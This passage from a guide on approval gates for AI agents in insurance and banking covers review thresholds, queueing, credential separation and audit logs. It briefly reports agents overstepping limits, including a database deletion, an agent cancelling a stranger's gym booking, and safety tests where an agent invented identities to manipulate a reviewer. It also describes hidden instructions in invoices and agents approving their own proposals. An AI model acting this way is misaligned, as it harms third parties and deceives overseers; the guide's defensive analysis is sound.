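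The other inputs are also less certain than they look. The €6 covers the reviewer's six minutes, but if waiting for approval costs another €3 per claim in phone calls and lost goodwill, the threshold becomes €750. If the true error rate is 1%, it becomes €1,000, and if it is 4%, €250. The insurer can still be confident that a possible loss of €50 doesn't justify a review and that one of €20,000 does. Between those amounts, estimating p separately for each type of claim would help more than refining a single overall estimate. IMDA's list of what makes agent errors more likely is a reasonable guide to which types to separate. It includes more freedom for the agent to choose its own steps, more complex tasks and more exposure to outside systems.

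The rule has two weaknesses. It relies on averages, which are a poor guide when a single error could ruin the organisation, so actions that risk such an error need a gate whatever the calculation shows. It also treats each error as separate. If an update makes the agent misread a clause in every policy, the first reviewer to notice saves the insurer from hundreds of further errors, and that review is worth far more than p × d × L. Low-value claims therefore still need some sampling after the fact.

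Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive nearly the same threshold from a mathematical model of a review team. In their version, a reviewer should check a draft when its chance of error exceeds the cost of reviewer time divided by the product of review effectiveness and loss. The ideal review time grows with the logarithm of the risk, so doubling the chance of error adds a fixed number of minutes rather than doubling the time. Six minutes makes sense as an average, but spending six minutes on every file would give simple claims too much time and difficult ones too little.

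The number of reviewers is often fixed, so the organisation has to choose which cases they see. It should rank cases by p × d × L ÷ c and start with the highest. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar value ranking on 720 answers about financial and scientific texts. Half the answers were deliberately wrong, and only a fifth of the total could be reviewed. Ranking by the chance of error alone found almost as many wrong answers as the value ranking. But it left 88% of all the wrong answers uncorrected, against 72% for the value ranking, which picked out more errors that could be corrected using the available evidence.

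That was a simulation in which fixed rules, not people, decided what was fixable. The value ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they tended to be harder to correct. That difficulty matters less for payments than for letters, because a reviewer who can't work out the right amount can still refuse to release the money. Park and colleagues gave no credit for blocking a wrong answer without correcting it.

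### Early, midway or at the end

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of ten steps is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 90% (0.99^10). This arithmetic is a weaker reason to put gates along the whole chain than it seems, though people often cite it. The table assumes that a reviewer catches 60% of the errors made so far and that someone then corrects them fully.

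| Where reviewers look | Chains still wrong at the end | Reviews per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9.6% | 0 |
| After step 1 | 9.0% | 1 |
| After step 5 | 6.8% | 1 |
| After step 10 | 3.8% | 1 |
| After steps 5 and 10 | 2.7% | 2 |
| After every step, checking that step only | 3.9% | 10 |

A single gate at the end works as well as ten gates along the way, with a tenth of the reviews, but only if the last reviewer can spot an error from step 2 as easily as one from step 10. The overlooked policy exclusion, for example, would be hard to spot in a finished payment order. If the catch rate at the end falls to 0.2, 7.6% of chains stay wrong, and the gate at step 5 becomes the better choice. An early gate is worth adding if it makes an error visible, if it keeps the agent from building on a mistake, or if harm can occur before the last step.

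The evidence on how errors accumulate is mixed. *Less Is More* (2026) tested chatbots that answer questions about program code. With one model, an agent free to use tools got 25% of tasks right, while a more constrained design got 58%. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, which would give roughly 60% success if each step were 90% reliable. According to the paper, compounding errors fit the results, but the study did not isolate the cause.

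Errors also seem to lead to further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined labelled failures from three standard tests of agents and estimated that in 20% to 48% of them the agent seemed to keep repeating or building on its earlier mistakes. The paper warns that such judgements are subjective. If they are roughly right, the 90% figure for error-free chains can still hold, as long as the 99% applies to steps with no mistake before them. The chains that do go wrong would contain several errors each, which makes them harder to untangle at the end.

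Another way to limit compounding errors is to make each step more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) breaks a task into the smallest possible pieces, so that the model handles one at a time and makes fewer mistakes. Raising the reliability of each of ten steps from 99% to 99.9% would raise that of the whole chain from 90% to 99%, a larger gain than any gate in the table achieves. But the method depends on someone having already defined the steps, and a judgment such as whether an exclusion covers a slow leak is harder to divide this way.

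Rework is a firmer reason to check midway. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models a user who confirms that a stretch of work looks right or, if it doesn't, finds the first wrong step, corrects it and waits while the agent redoes the rest. Frequent checks waste time on confirming, while rare ones lengthen the search and the redoing. The model always includes a check at the end and works backwards to find the other points that minimise the user's total time. *Sherlock* (2025) finds a similar pattern for automatic checks of an agent's work. On a limited budget, it covers the final steps first, then the opening ones, and then the middle steps that draw on the most inputs. At the insurer, automatic checks could cover the middle of the chain cheaply, leaving people to check the point where analysis leads to action.

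According to a case study for IMDA by the Bank of Singapore, part of OCBC, the bank's AI agents read tax filings, company reports and other documents and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. Staff review the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents and again before anyone relies on the memo. Reviewers can compare a figure with its source document more easily at the first check than after the figure has become part of a narrative.

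In May 2026 Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), told Bloomberg that banks should have human oversight at numerous points along a chain of AI processes, not just at the end. The interview appeared in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Her remark is not a rule, and in the same article her colleague Alain Otaegui suggested a looser standard of at least a minimum of "human on the loop" in highly automated compliance work.

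Following her advice literally would be expensive. If 300 of the insurer's claims need review each day, checking each one once takes 30 hours and costs €1,800, while checking each one three times takes 90 hours and costs €5,400. Later checks also find fewer errors. If the first reviewer removes 60% of the errors, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.8%, and a second identical review is worth its cost only where more than €1,250 is at stake. The real threshold is higher still, because the errors the first reviewer missed are probably harder to see. A bank could achieve the aim of the advice at lower cost by checking every case at the boundary and only a sample at the earlier points.

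The system in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* has review points at intake, planning and result, and at each one reviewers could send the work back to the agent. The study's authors work for Zafin, a Toronto firm that makes software for banks, and they studied the firm's own platform. Over 49 requests, staff estimated that the agents had saved 53% of the effort on average, with estimates of 38% on a complex pricing system and 76% on a simpler, mostly visual application. People intervened an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of two.

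Zafin's figures suggest that an agent can still produce savings with several gates in place, but the savings are estimates by the developers and their team leaders, with no comparison group. The figures provide little evidence of whether the gates worked. The study did not measure quality, and its count of interventions mixes corrections with clarifications, so it can't show how many errors any of the three gates stopped.

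### Checking that reviewers can carry the load

The 300 claims a day take 30 hours to review. Four reviewers working eight hours each have 32 hours, but this may not be enough because claims arrive unevenly and reviewers lose the time they spend waiting for work in quiet hours.

In the standard model of a queue, waiting times rise sharply as a reviewer nears full capacity. Suppose one reviewer can handle ten claims an hour, claims arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around six minutes. If the reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the time (the utilisation), a claim waits on average ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × 6 minutes before anyone opens it. At 80% utilisation, or eight claims an hour, the average wait is 24 minutes. At 95%, or nine and a half claims an hour, it is 114 minutes, almost five times as long.

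The general formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use also includes a factor for how much review times vary. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would halve to 12 and 57 minutes. A mix of easy claims and a few very long ones would lengthen the waits. Sharing a queue shortens waits considerably. Under the same assumptions, four reviewers sharing one queue of 300 claims a day would be busy 94% of the time, and claims would wait about 21 minutes. A fifth reviewer would cut utilisation to 75% and the wait to about two minutes, for an extra €480 a day at the example's rates.

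The 21-minute figure also applies only to an ordinary day. If a storm raises the number of claims needing review to 400, four reviewers will have 80 left by evening, and the backlog will grow every day until the volume drops.

Reviewers under that kind of pressure are unlikely to keep reading at the same pace. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a sensible reviewer responds to a long queue by checking less, because time spent on one file delays the others. In their worked example, when risky drafts became more common, the chance of error that justified checking a draft rose from 11% to 33%, so scrutiny fell as the work became more dangerous. The result comes from a model of ideal reviewers, not from observing real ones, but it offers a reason for the fall in d other than laziness. The insurer should therefore base its threshold on the catch rate it gets on a busy day.

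Errors that get past the gate also create work later. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, AI assistance cuts the average time per task from an hour to 51 minutes but still lengthens the queue at moderate workloads, because a few missed errors come back as very long corrections. At the insurer, 2% of the 1,000 daily claims, or 20, are wrong. If the 300 reviewed claims contain a proportional share of these, the gate catches three or four and about 16 get through. If half of those came back as complaints that took an hour each, the same five reviewers would have about 38 hours of work a day instead of 30, raising their utilisation from 75% to about 95%.

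*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk tier and period of time, and tracking signs of strain such as queue age and approvals per hour. Above that maximum, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Slowing the agent is unpopular because speed was the reason for buying it. The insurer could instead raise its threshold from €500 to, say, €800 for the week of the storm. More errors would get through, but a manager would have decided which ones to accept, whereas reviewers who skim to keep up miss errors at random.

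### What oversight costs in practice

The most widely repeated estimate of these costs comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, published in summer 2026, which puts human oversight at 70–75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent that does customer service for a bank. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, make up 20–25%. Others repeat the figure, including a technology executive at the database company MongoDB in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, but it comes from McKinsey's own analysis. McKinsey doesn't say in the article how many banks the analysis covers or how it measured oversight. The estimate also excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure and the engineers who maintain the agent.

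McKinsey expects specialists in risk and other areas to review 10–20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. The insurer's 30% and the share of tickets that Dayos sends to an engineer for approval are both above that range. McKinsey estimates that, even with the reviews, the cost of opening an account can fall from $50–150 per customer to $10–30.

Its advice is to spend less effort on token prices and more on reducing exceptions and simplifying reviews. On McKinsey's proportions, the insurer would spend roughly €500–640 a day on tokens, alongside its €1,800 on review. Halving the price of tokens would save around €300 a day at most. A clearer screen that cut each review from six minutes to four would save €600 a day and lower the threshold from €500 to €333, so the insurer could afford to check smaller claims. The gain depends on reviewers catching as much as before. If the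 faster review lowers the catch rate from 0.6 to 0.4, the threshold returns to €500.

Those proportions may already be shifting. *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*, a Reuters report carried by CNA in November 2026, describes a newer McKinsey study, which found that token spending could easily reach 20% of banks' total labour costs as agents exchange more messages with one another. Oversight would then be a smaller share of the total cost even if banks employed just as many reviewers.

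## Building a pause the agent cannot skip

Once the insurer has decided that a person must approve every large claim, its software has to prevent the agent from paying one without that approval. Most of the measures this requires are older than AI agents, including maker-checker and safeguards that stop a lost message from causing a second payment.

### One payment from proposal to execution

Take a claim for a kitchen damaged by a burst pipe. The agent has read the file, found that the policy covers the loss and set the amount at €4,200. The payment then goes through five stages:

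1. The agent submits a proposal in a fixed form, with separate fields for the action, claim number, amount, payee, bank account and versions of the documents it used.
2. A policy check compares the proposal with the insurer's rules and decides whether to allow it, deny it or ask a person.
3. If a person has to decide, the workflow saves the proposal and everything it needs to resume, then stops.
4. A reviewer looks at the proposal and the evidence, and answers.
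5. The executor, a separate program that holds the credentials for payments, confirms that a valid approval exists and pays.

The policy check should follow fixed rules. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against leaving it to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent making the request. Hidden instructions in an invoice could cause that model to classify a payment as low-risk. A model can still assess the request if fixed rules check its assessment afterwards. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends enforcing the rules at the gateway that the agent's tool calls pass through.

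The check can return obligations along with a decision. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a design proposal from SuperAgentX AI, defines it as Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ), where q is the request, Π the set of policies, d the decision and Γ the list of obligations attached to it. For the kitchen claim, d might be "allow" and Γ "after a claims reviewer approves, with an entry in the log". The insurer could then add an obligation, such as a second reviewer for new bank accounts, without rewriting the rules on who may pay.

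A check that examines only one request at a time will miss a change of bank details followed by a payment. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) therefore calls for a check that also uses the user's original request, the agent's earlier actions and the data the agent has read. If this information is not enough to decide, the system can defer the action until it has more assurance.

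The workflow should save its state and stop when it requests approval, because a program that keeps running while it waits can crash, and its replacement may have no record of the request. AWS's AgentCore ends a session after 15 minutes if the wait blocks the platform's health check.

A designer also has to choose how much to stop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if the agent carries on, a rejection may arrive after other steps have built on the action, but if everything stops, one doubtful case holds up unrelated work. An Internet-Draft by Sato, which is an individual's proposal and not an adopted standard, prohibits state changes while a human decision is pending and deals with read-only operations separately. The insurer could apply this to a single claim. The agent could then keep reading the kitchen file and working on other claims, but it could not tell this claimant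 that the money is on its way.

### Why the agent must not hold the credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof that the sender may do something. An agent that holds the payment credential can bypass the gate and send payment instructions directly to the bank. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes an emerging rule that no single party may request, approve and execute the same movement of money. This rule extends maker-checker by explicitly including execution.

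When the payment system enforces the limit, it refuses a large payment that lacks approval, whatever the agent has concluded. Adding "never pay a large claim without approval" to the agent's instructions is still worthwhile, since it should reduce the number of bad proposals. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a warning in the prompt leaves the agent with exactly the same powers. The agent may misread the instruction or follow a contrary one hidden in a claimant's email.

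The guide repeats a practitioner's account from spring 2026 in which an agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds. The company couldn't restore its backups because the same credentials gave access to both the database and the backups. Nobody has independently confirmed the story, but any organisation can check whether its own credentials give access to both.

SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a smaller case. A man in Melbourne asked his personal AI assistant, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude, to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the person ahead, which moved the man from fourth to third, and could not undo the cancellation.

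An approval request would have been a poor fix here, because the agent would have asked the man who wanted the place. The booking system should have blocked the cancellation. IMDA's framework, updated in May 2026 with a case study on applying it to OpenClaw, lists access controls, guardrails and human approvals as separate controls. Access controls limit what an agent can see or change, while guardrails monitor and constrain its behaviour. If a designer relies on approvals alone, reviewers also have to do the work of the other two controls.

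Indirect routes matter as much as direct ones. An agent without the payment credential might still fetch it from a password store, change its own permissions or ask a helper program to pay. At the insurer, the easiest route to overlook is the table where the gate stores approvals, because an agent that can write to it can approve its own proposals. The application that reviewers use to give approval needs protection too. In AWS's design, it holds the credentials that release a paused workflow, so anyone who controls it can release paused workflows.

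An agent may also try to manipulate the reviewer. According to SC Media, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 safety test runs of agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the most serious, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. Nobody was harmed, but the tests are a good reason to fill the approval screen from the insurer's own records and clearly label the agent's explanation as the agent's.

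### The fault behind each safeguard

An approval must name the exact amount, recipient and account. If the gate records only "claim 48213: approved", the agent could later raise the amount, or a thief could send in a new account number, and the approval would still appear to cover the payment. The approval should also cover the claim's documents. A program can do this by recording a hash of them, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. Before paying, the executor computes the hash again and refuses to pay if the two differ.

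The fingerprint protects the reviewer only if the screen shows the same data that the program fingerprinted. If the summary on screen shows €4,200 but the stored proposal is for €42,000, the reviewer unknowingly approves the larger payment, and the fingerprint check still passes.

When a reviewer edits a proposal, the safer design treats the edited version as a new proposal and sends it to someone else. If the reviewer changes a payment from €4,200 to €4,700 and the executor pays at once, the reviewer has acted as both maker and checker.

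**Expiry.** An approval that lapses after a few hours forces someone to check again before a delayed payment goes out. If the executor breaks down on Friday and recovers on Monday, the landlord's insurer may already have paid for the kitchen. Standing approvals, which cover future actions of the same pattern, need tighter limits. AWS advises tying each one to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, making it revocable, and excluding higher-risk actions or asking for regular reconfirmation. For example, the insurer might approve €90 a night to a named hotel until the kitchen is usable, but shouldn't approve hotel payments in general.

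Facts can change within minutes, so an expiry time on an approval is not enough. Just before paying, the executor should read the insurer's records again to confirm that the claim is still open, the account is the same and nobody has already paid. If any of this has changed, the proposal goes back to the reviewer.

It should also confirm that the proposal comes from the agent's current run. If one run stalls and the system starts another, the old run may resume later and submit a proposal based on an outdated file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends assigning a new number each time a run takes ownership of the task and having the receiving system reject anything with an old number.

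**Preventing double payments.** If the connection drops after the executor sends a payment but before the bank replies, the executor can't tell whether the bank has paid. If this happened once in every 1,000 payments, an insurer that tried again each time would pay about one claimant a day twice. Attaching a unique key to each payment prevents this, because a bank that recognises the key returns the original result instead of paying again. The executor has to store the key before it sends the payment, so that a replacement program can use the same key after a crash.

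When a receiving system doesn't support such keys, the guide advises against promising that an action will happen exactly once. The executor should mark the outcome as unknown, and someone should check with the bank before anyone retries.

The key should identify the debt, for example "claim 48213, payment 1". If the software generates a random key for each approval, an agent that mistakenly proposes the same payment again can get a second approval with a new key, and the debt can be paid twice.

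**Timeouts.** If nobody responds to an approval request before the deadline, the software should refuse the agent permission to pay and leave the claim open for staff. If it marks the claim "refused" instead, it makes an automated decision about the claimant that no person has considered, and data protection law may apply to that decision.

Waiting for approval sometimes does more harm than making a payment without review. For such emergencies, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a bypass that records who used it, why they used it, the scope of the exception, the evidence available and the required follow-up.

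### The gate in pseudocode

```
AGENT  (no payment credential, no write access to approvals)
  submit {claim, payment_no, run_no, amount, payee, account,
          document_versions}

GATE
  result = check_rules(proposal)
  log(proposal, result)
  DENY   -> stop
  ALLOW  -> store approval(fingerprint, rule, expiry)
  ASK    -> save proposal, set deadline, notify reviewer, stop

  when an authorised reviewer answers:
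    APPROVE -> store approval(fingerprint, reviewer, expiry)
    EDIT    -> new proposal, different reviewer
    REJECT  -> close proposal, leave claim open for staff
    PASS ON -> notify reviewer with more authority
  when the deadline passes:
    keep holding, notify next reviewer

EXECUTOR  (only holder of the payment credential)
  require an approval that is unexpired and matches the fingerprint
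  require claim open, account unchanged, run_no current, debt unpaid
  if a requirement fails: do not pay, return to reviewer
  key = claim + payment_no
  log("about to pay", key)
  reply = bank.pay(amount, account, key)
  no reply -> retry with the same key
              (or mark UNKNOWN if the bank ignores keys)
  log(reply)
```

The executor pays only when it finds an approval. If the gate crashes, it issues no new approvals and new payments stop, which engineers call failing closed. A program that paid claims unless the gate blocked them would fail open, paying every claim during the same crash.

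### An approval queue that failed its audit

Stephanie Jarmak, who wrote *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, built an approval gate that failed open. It queued decisions that the agent was not permitted to make. The agent was supposed to prepare an action, then wait for a person to answer before execution continued. An audit found ways around the gate. Some scripts kept running when a component they needed was missing, and the code that assembled commands could send them to execution without the validation the gate was supposed to enforce. The system could therefore report that approval existed even when an action had bypassed the person.

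A second control had a similar fault. It was meant to block any code change until someone had reproduced the bug, but it stopped doing so when a required program was missing from the machine. These are one engineer's accounts of their own systems, so they can't establish how common the problem is. The fault can go unnoticed because a gate that fails open looks normal as long as all its parts are running.

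A test with a single rejected payment would have exposed the fault in the n8n workflows that ignored a rejection. Jarmak's queue had a different fault and might have passed that test. To find it, a tester has to remove the gate's components one by one, in an environment where a failure can't move real money, and see whether the action still goes through.

The guide adds three permission tests. The agent should fail when it attempts the forbidden action under its ordinary identity. With the approved permission, it should succeed at the intended action but still fail at similar, harmful ones. For the insurer, the tester would have the agent try to pay €4,200 without approval, pay it with approval, and then try to use the same approval to pay €4,201 or another account. The results hold only for the configuration tested, so the insurer should repeat the tests whenever it changes a role, a permission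 or a connected system.

### Where AWS and Cloudflare differ

Off-the-shelf workflow tools provide the pause, but the developer still has to build much of the approval gate. In AWS Step Functions, the workflow issues a token and stops until the approval application returns it with a success or failure. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a similar pause that can last for months without keeping an agent running. The two systems differ more in how they handle unanswered requests.

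On AWS, the developer sets a time limit on the waiting step and routes an expired request to another step, which typically escalates it or blocks the action. On Cloudflare, the developer's own code handles a missing answer. One of Cloudflare's examples correctly reports an error and stops. Its basic example sets a seven-day limit but then processes the expense without checking that it was approved. If a timeout returns an empty answer, as the other example assumes, a developer who copied the basic version would pay unapproved expenses after a week. Developers can check for this by letting a test request expire before going live.

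Cloudflare also offers a pause for agents that write and run their own code. After approval, the system reruns the code from the start, using logged results for the calls it had already completed, and then makes the approved call. This avoids repeating earlier actions, but if the code looked up a bank account before the pause, the rerun will use the old result even if the account has since changed. The fresh checks therefore have to run in the executor, outside the replayed code.

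### What the record should contain

A later reviewer should be able to reconstruct the payment without asking the agent what happened. For the kitchen claim, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it lets a later reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Claim 48213, payment 1 | Whether anyone paid it twice |
| Proposer | Claims agent, version 14, run 2 | Which model, instructions and tools were in use |
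| Proposed action | Pay €4,200 to the policyholder, account ending 3391 | Whether the payment matched the proposal |
| Evidence | Claim file version 7, policy wording, repair invoice of €4,450, fingerprint | What the reviewer could see at the time |
| Policy result | Ask a person, under version 5 of the large-claim rule | Why the gate opened |
| Request | Sent 10:02, deadline 14:02, no escalation | How long the claim waited |
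| Reviewer | Staff number 217, logged in personally, opened the file at 10:31 | Whether this person had authority |
| Answer | Approved unchanged at 10:37, valid until 18:00; "pipe burst covered, €250 excess deducted" | How long the review took and what it rested on |
| Checks before payment | 10:38: claim open, account unchanged, run current, debt unpaid | Whether the facts still held |
| Execution | First attempt unanswered; second attempt, same key, returned the bank's reference | Whether the retry was safe |
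| Final state | €4,200 paid once, matched to the bank statement the next day | Whether the record agrees with the outside world |

AWS asks teams to record the operation, the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the decision and any escalation. Those fields document the approval but not the payment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also calls for recording the actor, the input the agent worked from, the effect it requested, the response and the resulting state. An investigator needs both sets because the agent can make a wrong payment even after a sound approval.

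### What a log proves

An append-only log lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. Many such logs are also tamper-evident because each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it. If someone alters Tuesday's approval, every later fingerprint stops matching. A person with full control of the log could still recompute the whole chain, so the insurer can regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the team, such as its auditor.

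This makes it hard to change an approval record without being noticed, but it doesn't guarantee that the entries are true. If a reviewer uses a colleague's login, the log will record the wrong name. An entry such as "opened at 10:31" shows that the file was on the screen, but it doesn't show that anyone read it.

The log can also be incomplete, because a payment that bypasses the gate may leave no entry. To find such payments, the insurer has to start from the bank statement rather than the log and look for a matching approval for every payment.

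An audit trail labeled immutable may still be editable. Cloudflare's sample code for an "immutable audit trail" creates an ordinary database table, and nothing in the sample stops the same program from editing or deleting its rows. The sample also records an approval before it releases the workflow, so the log could include an approval that never took effect. In the accompanying approval screen, the web page supplies the approver's name, and the example fills in "admin" for everyone. These are teaching examples that developers can be expected to adapt, but if a firm used them unchanged, its log would be very weak evidence of what was approved and by whom.

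### Singapore's SAFR proposal

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), financial institutions and technology companies released a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Its design puts a checkpoint after every decision an agent makes, before the decision is carried out. Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trades, credit approvals and insurance claim settlements among the actions the design could cover.

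Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* describes four components that share one structured record of the agent's proposed action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. The first component confirms that the agent is on the institution's register. The second, a controls repository, holds rules drawn from law, internal policy, product terms and the customer's instructions. The third, a "disposition engine", applies those rules to the proposed action, and the fourth, a tamper-evident, append-only log, records each decision.

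The engine can deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe an action. Only "escalate" is an approval gate; "observe" lets the action proceed and flags it for monitoring. At the insurer, the engine might auto-execute or observe small payments, escalate large ones and deny any attempt by the agent to change bank details.

According to Fintech News Singapore, an institution can connect its agents either by having them produce the required record before each action or by using a gateway to intercept the calls that existing agents send. The gateway looks safer for a firm that doesn't fully trust its agents, because it doesn't rely on them to declare what they are about to do. But it protects only the routes that pass through it, so the agents still must not have their own payment credentials. If the agents produce the records themselves, the firm should make its payment system reject any request that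 arrives without one.

The paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. In its announcement, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), MAS says the payment uses increase efficiency and reduce friction. These are benefits of automation and don't show how many wrong payments the checkpoints stop.

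SAFR is an industry proposal, despite MAS's role in it. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't anticipate future guidance. A bank in Singapore can therefore build its gates differently without breaking any rule. MAS has also invited firms to help shape later versions.

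## Decision gates: approval before money moves

Software can hold a payment, but someone has to decide which actions a decision gate covers, what size of action needs approval, who can approve it and what the approver sees. Well-documented failures at financial firms show how these choices can go wrong.

### Which actions count

Approval before money moves applies most obviously to payments. It also applies to refunds, which send money out even though staff may think of them as corrections. A trade commits a firm to pay or deliver later, and a credit decision either commits a bank to lend or denies an applicant the money.

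Ledger entries are the easiest to overlook because they only move figures between an organisation's own accounts, but later payments depend on those figures. If the insurer's agent wrongly records a debt of €8,000 to a builder, the next routine payment run may send the money without anyone asking where the debt came from. A practical test for requiring approval is whether an action moves money, commits the organisation to moving it, or changes a record that someone will later pay from.

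Some actions that meet this test don't need a reviewer. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, suggests considering an action's sensitivity and its effect on outsiders, as well as its severity and reversibility. The agent should not be able to change a spending limit or the list of approved payees, since either ability would let it bypass the approval gate.

### Limits per payment and in total

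Suppose the expected-loss rule leads the insurer to let its agent pay claims of up to €2,000 without review. This limit is easy to get around because it applies to single payments. A thief who knows the limit can file five claims for €1,900 each. An agent may also split a €5,700 debt into three payments because the builder sent three invoices.

The insurer therefore also needs running totals for each claim, each bank account and everything the agent pays in a day. The total per claim detects the split debt, and the total per account detects the thief's false claims unless each names a different account. A cap on the daily total limits losses from causes nobody foresaw. If the 700 claims a day that no one reviews average €600, the agent normally pays out €420,000 without approval, and the insurer might set the cap at €500,000. If a faulty update made the agent pay €1,990 on every claim, the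 cap would stop it after 251 payments. Without the cap, it would pay out almost €1.4 million that day.

The totals should cover a rolling period, because a counter that resets at midnight allows one payment just before the reset and another just after. After a storm, legitimate payments will sometimes reach the daily cap. A manager should then raise the cap for the day and record why.

EU payment rules also combine the two kinds of limit. A bank may skip its usual customer authentication for an online payment of up to €30, but only until such payments total €100 or there have been five in a row, depending on which limit the bank uses.

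Many firms also require approval for any payment to a new recipient. For an insurer, that rule would send nearly every claim to a reviewer, because most people claim rarely and the insurer has never paid them before. It is better to check whether the account matches the one the customer pays premiums from. If it doesn't, an employee should call the customer on a number that was on file before the claim arrived, because a thief who supplied a new account number may have supplied a new phone number too. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account. This catches many mistyped numbers, but not a thief who has opened an account in the claimant's name.

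### One approver or two

If two approvers each catch 60% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%, because the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first misses. Real approvers' mistakes are rarely independent, because they read the same screen, have had the same training and know that someone else is checking too. A second approver adds most by checking something different. At the insurer, the first could decide whether the policy covers the loss and whether the amount is right. The second could compare the payee, the account and the total leaving the company with the insurer's own records.

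The person who requested a payment, anyone who gains from it, and anyone who reports to either of them should not approve it. When an agent submits the request, the real requester is easy to miss because the agent's name is on it. If a claims manager tells the agent to settle a file by Friday, that manager is in effect the maker, and someone else has to be the checker. A second AI agent can help screen proposals, but it shouldn't count as an approver. If it runs on the same model, it may misread the same policy clause in the same way.

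### Two errors that passed Citibank's approvers

Two failures at Citibank show how a payment can get past several people. Neither involved an AI agent, but similar reviewers would check an agent's proposals on similar screens.

In August 2020 the bank was handling loan payments from Revlon, the cosmetics company, to its lenders. It meant to send about $7.8 million in interest and keep about $894 million of principal inside the bank while it processed a restructuring of the loan. According to BTW Media, it also sent the principal to 315 lender accounts.

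The payment had gone through a "six-eye" procedure, which Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* describes as a maker and a checker followed by an approver's final review. The law firm Cadwalader explains that the software sent every payment outside the bank unless someone overrode that default. Overriding it required entries in three fields, but all three people believed that filling in the field labelled PRINCIPAL was enough. BTW Media adds that the final warning did not show the total or that principal would leave the bank.

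A fourth approver with the same belief would probably have approved the payment too. A fixed rule comparing the outgoing total with the expected $7.8 million would have stopped it, since the actual total was more than 100 times as large. Software that kept money inside the bank by default would also have helped, because the same misunderstanding could then at worst have delayed the interest.

Ten investment managers refused to return more than $500 million that their clients had received, and a trial court let them keep it. An appeals court overturned that ruling because the unusual circumstances should have alerted the lenders to a mistake (Law360, 2022). Citi settled with all ten managers in December 2022, more than two years after the payment, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

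According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the trial court had suggested a simple precaution. Before each payment, the bank would send a notice stating the exact amount and purpose and warning that any excess is an error. The insurer could likewise tell the kitchen claimant to expect €4,200. If €42,000 then arrived, the claimant could hardly argue that the insurer had meant to send it.

The second error came in April 2024, when Citi credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) reports that a sanctions filter had blocked four small payments to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they stayed stuck, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee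 failed to delete. A second official assigned to check the entry also missed the error.

A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry posted, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. No money left Citi, which said its controls would also have stopped any funds from leaving. The bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year, down from 13 the year before.

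Almost any ceiling on the amount field would have blocked the $81 trillion entry, and so would a comparison with the original $280. These checks have to cover every route to the ledger, including the screens staff use only when the normal ones fail.

The third approver of the Revlon payment in 2020 reviewed the same transaction as the first two and missed the error. In 2024, the third person found the $81 trillion error while looking at balances, where an error of that size stood out. Two publicised failures can't show how often approvers catch mistakes, since the mistakes they catch rarely make the news. They do suggest that the last checker should look at different information about the payment from the earlier approvers, and that fixed limits should catch gross errors.

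### What the reviewer should see

For the kitchen claim, a useful approval screen might contain the following:

| Item | What the screen shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €4,200 will leave the insurer, bringing the total paid on this claim to €4,200 | The stored proposal and the payment system |
| Recipient | The policyholder, account ending 3391, which also pays the premiums | Customer records |
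| Reason | Burst pipe, the clause that covers it and the €250 excess | The policy wording, beside the agent's stated reason |
| Source documents | Repair invoice for €4,450 and the plumber's report | The original files |
| Differences from the usual case | Invoice 30% above the average for similar repairs; account unchanged | Fixed rules that compare the claim with past ones |
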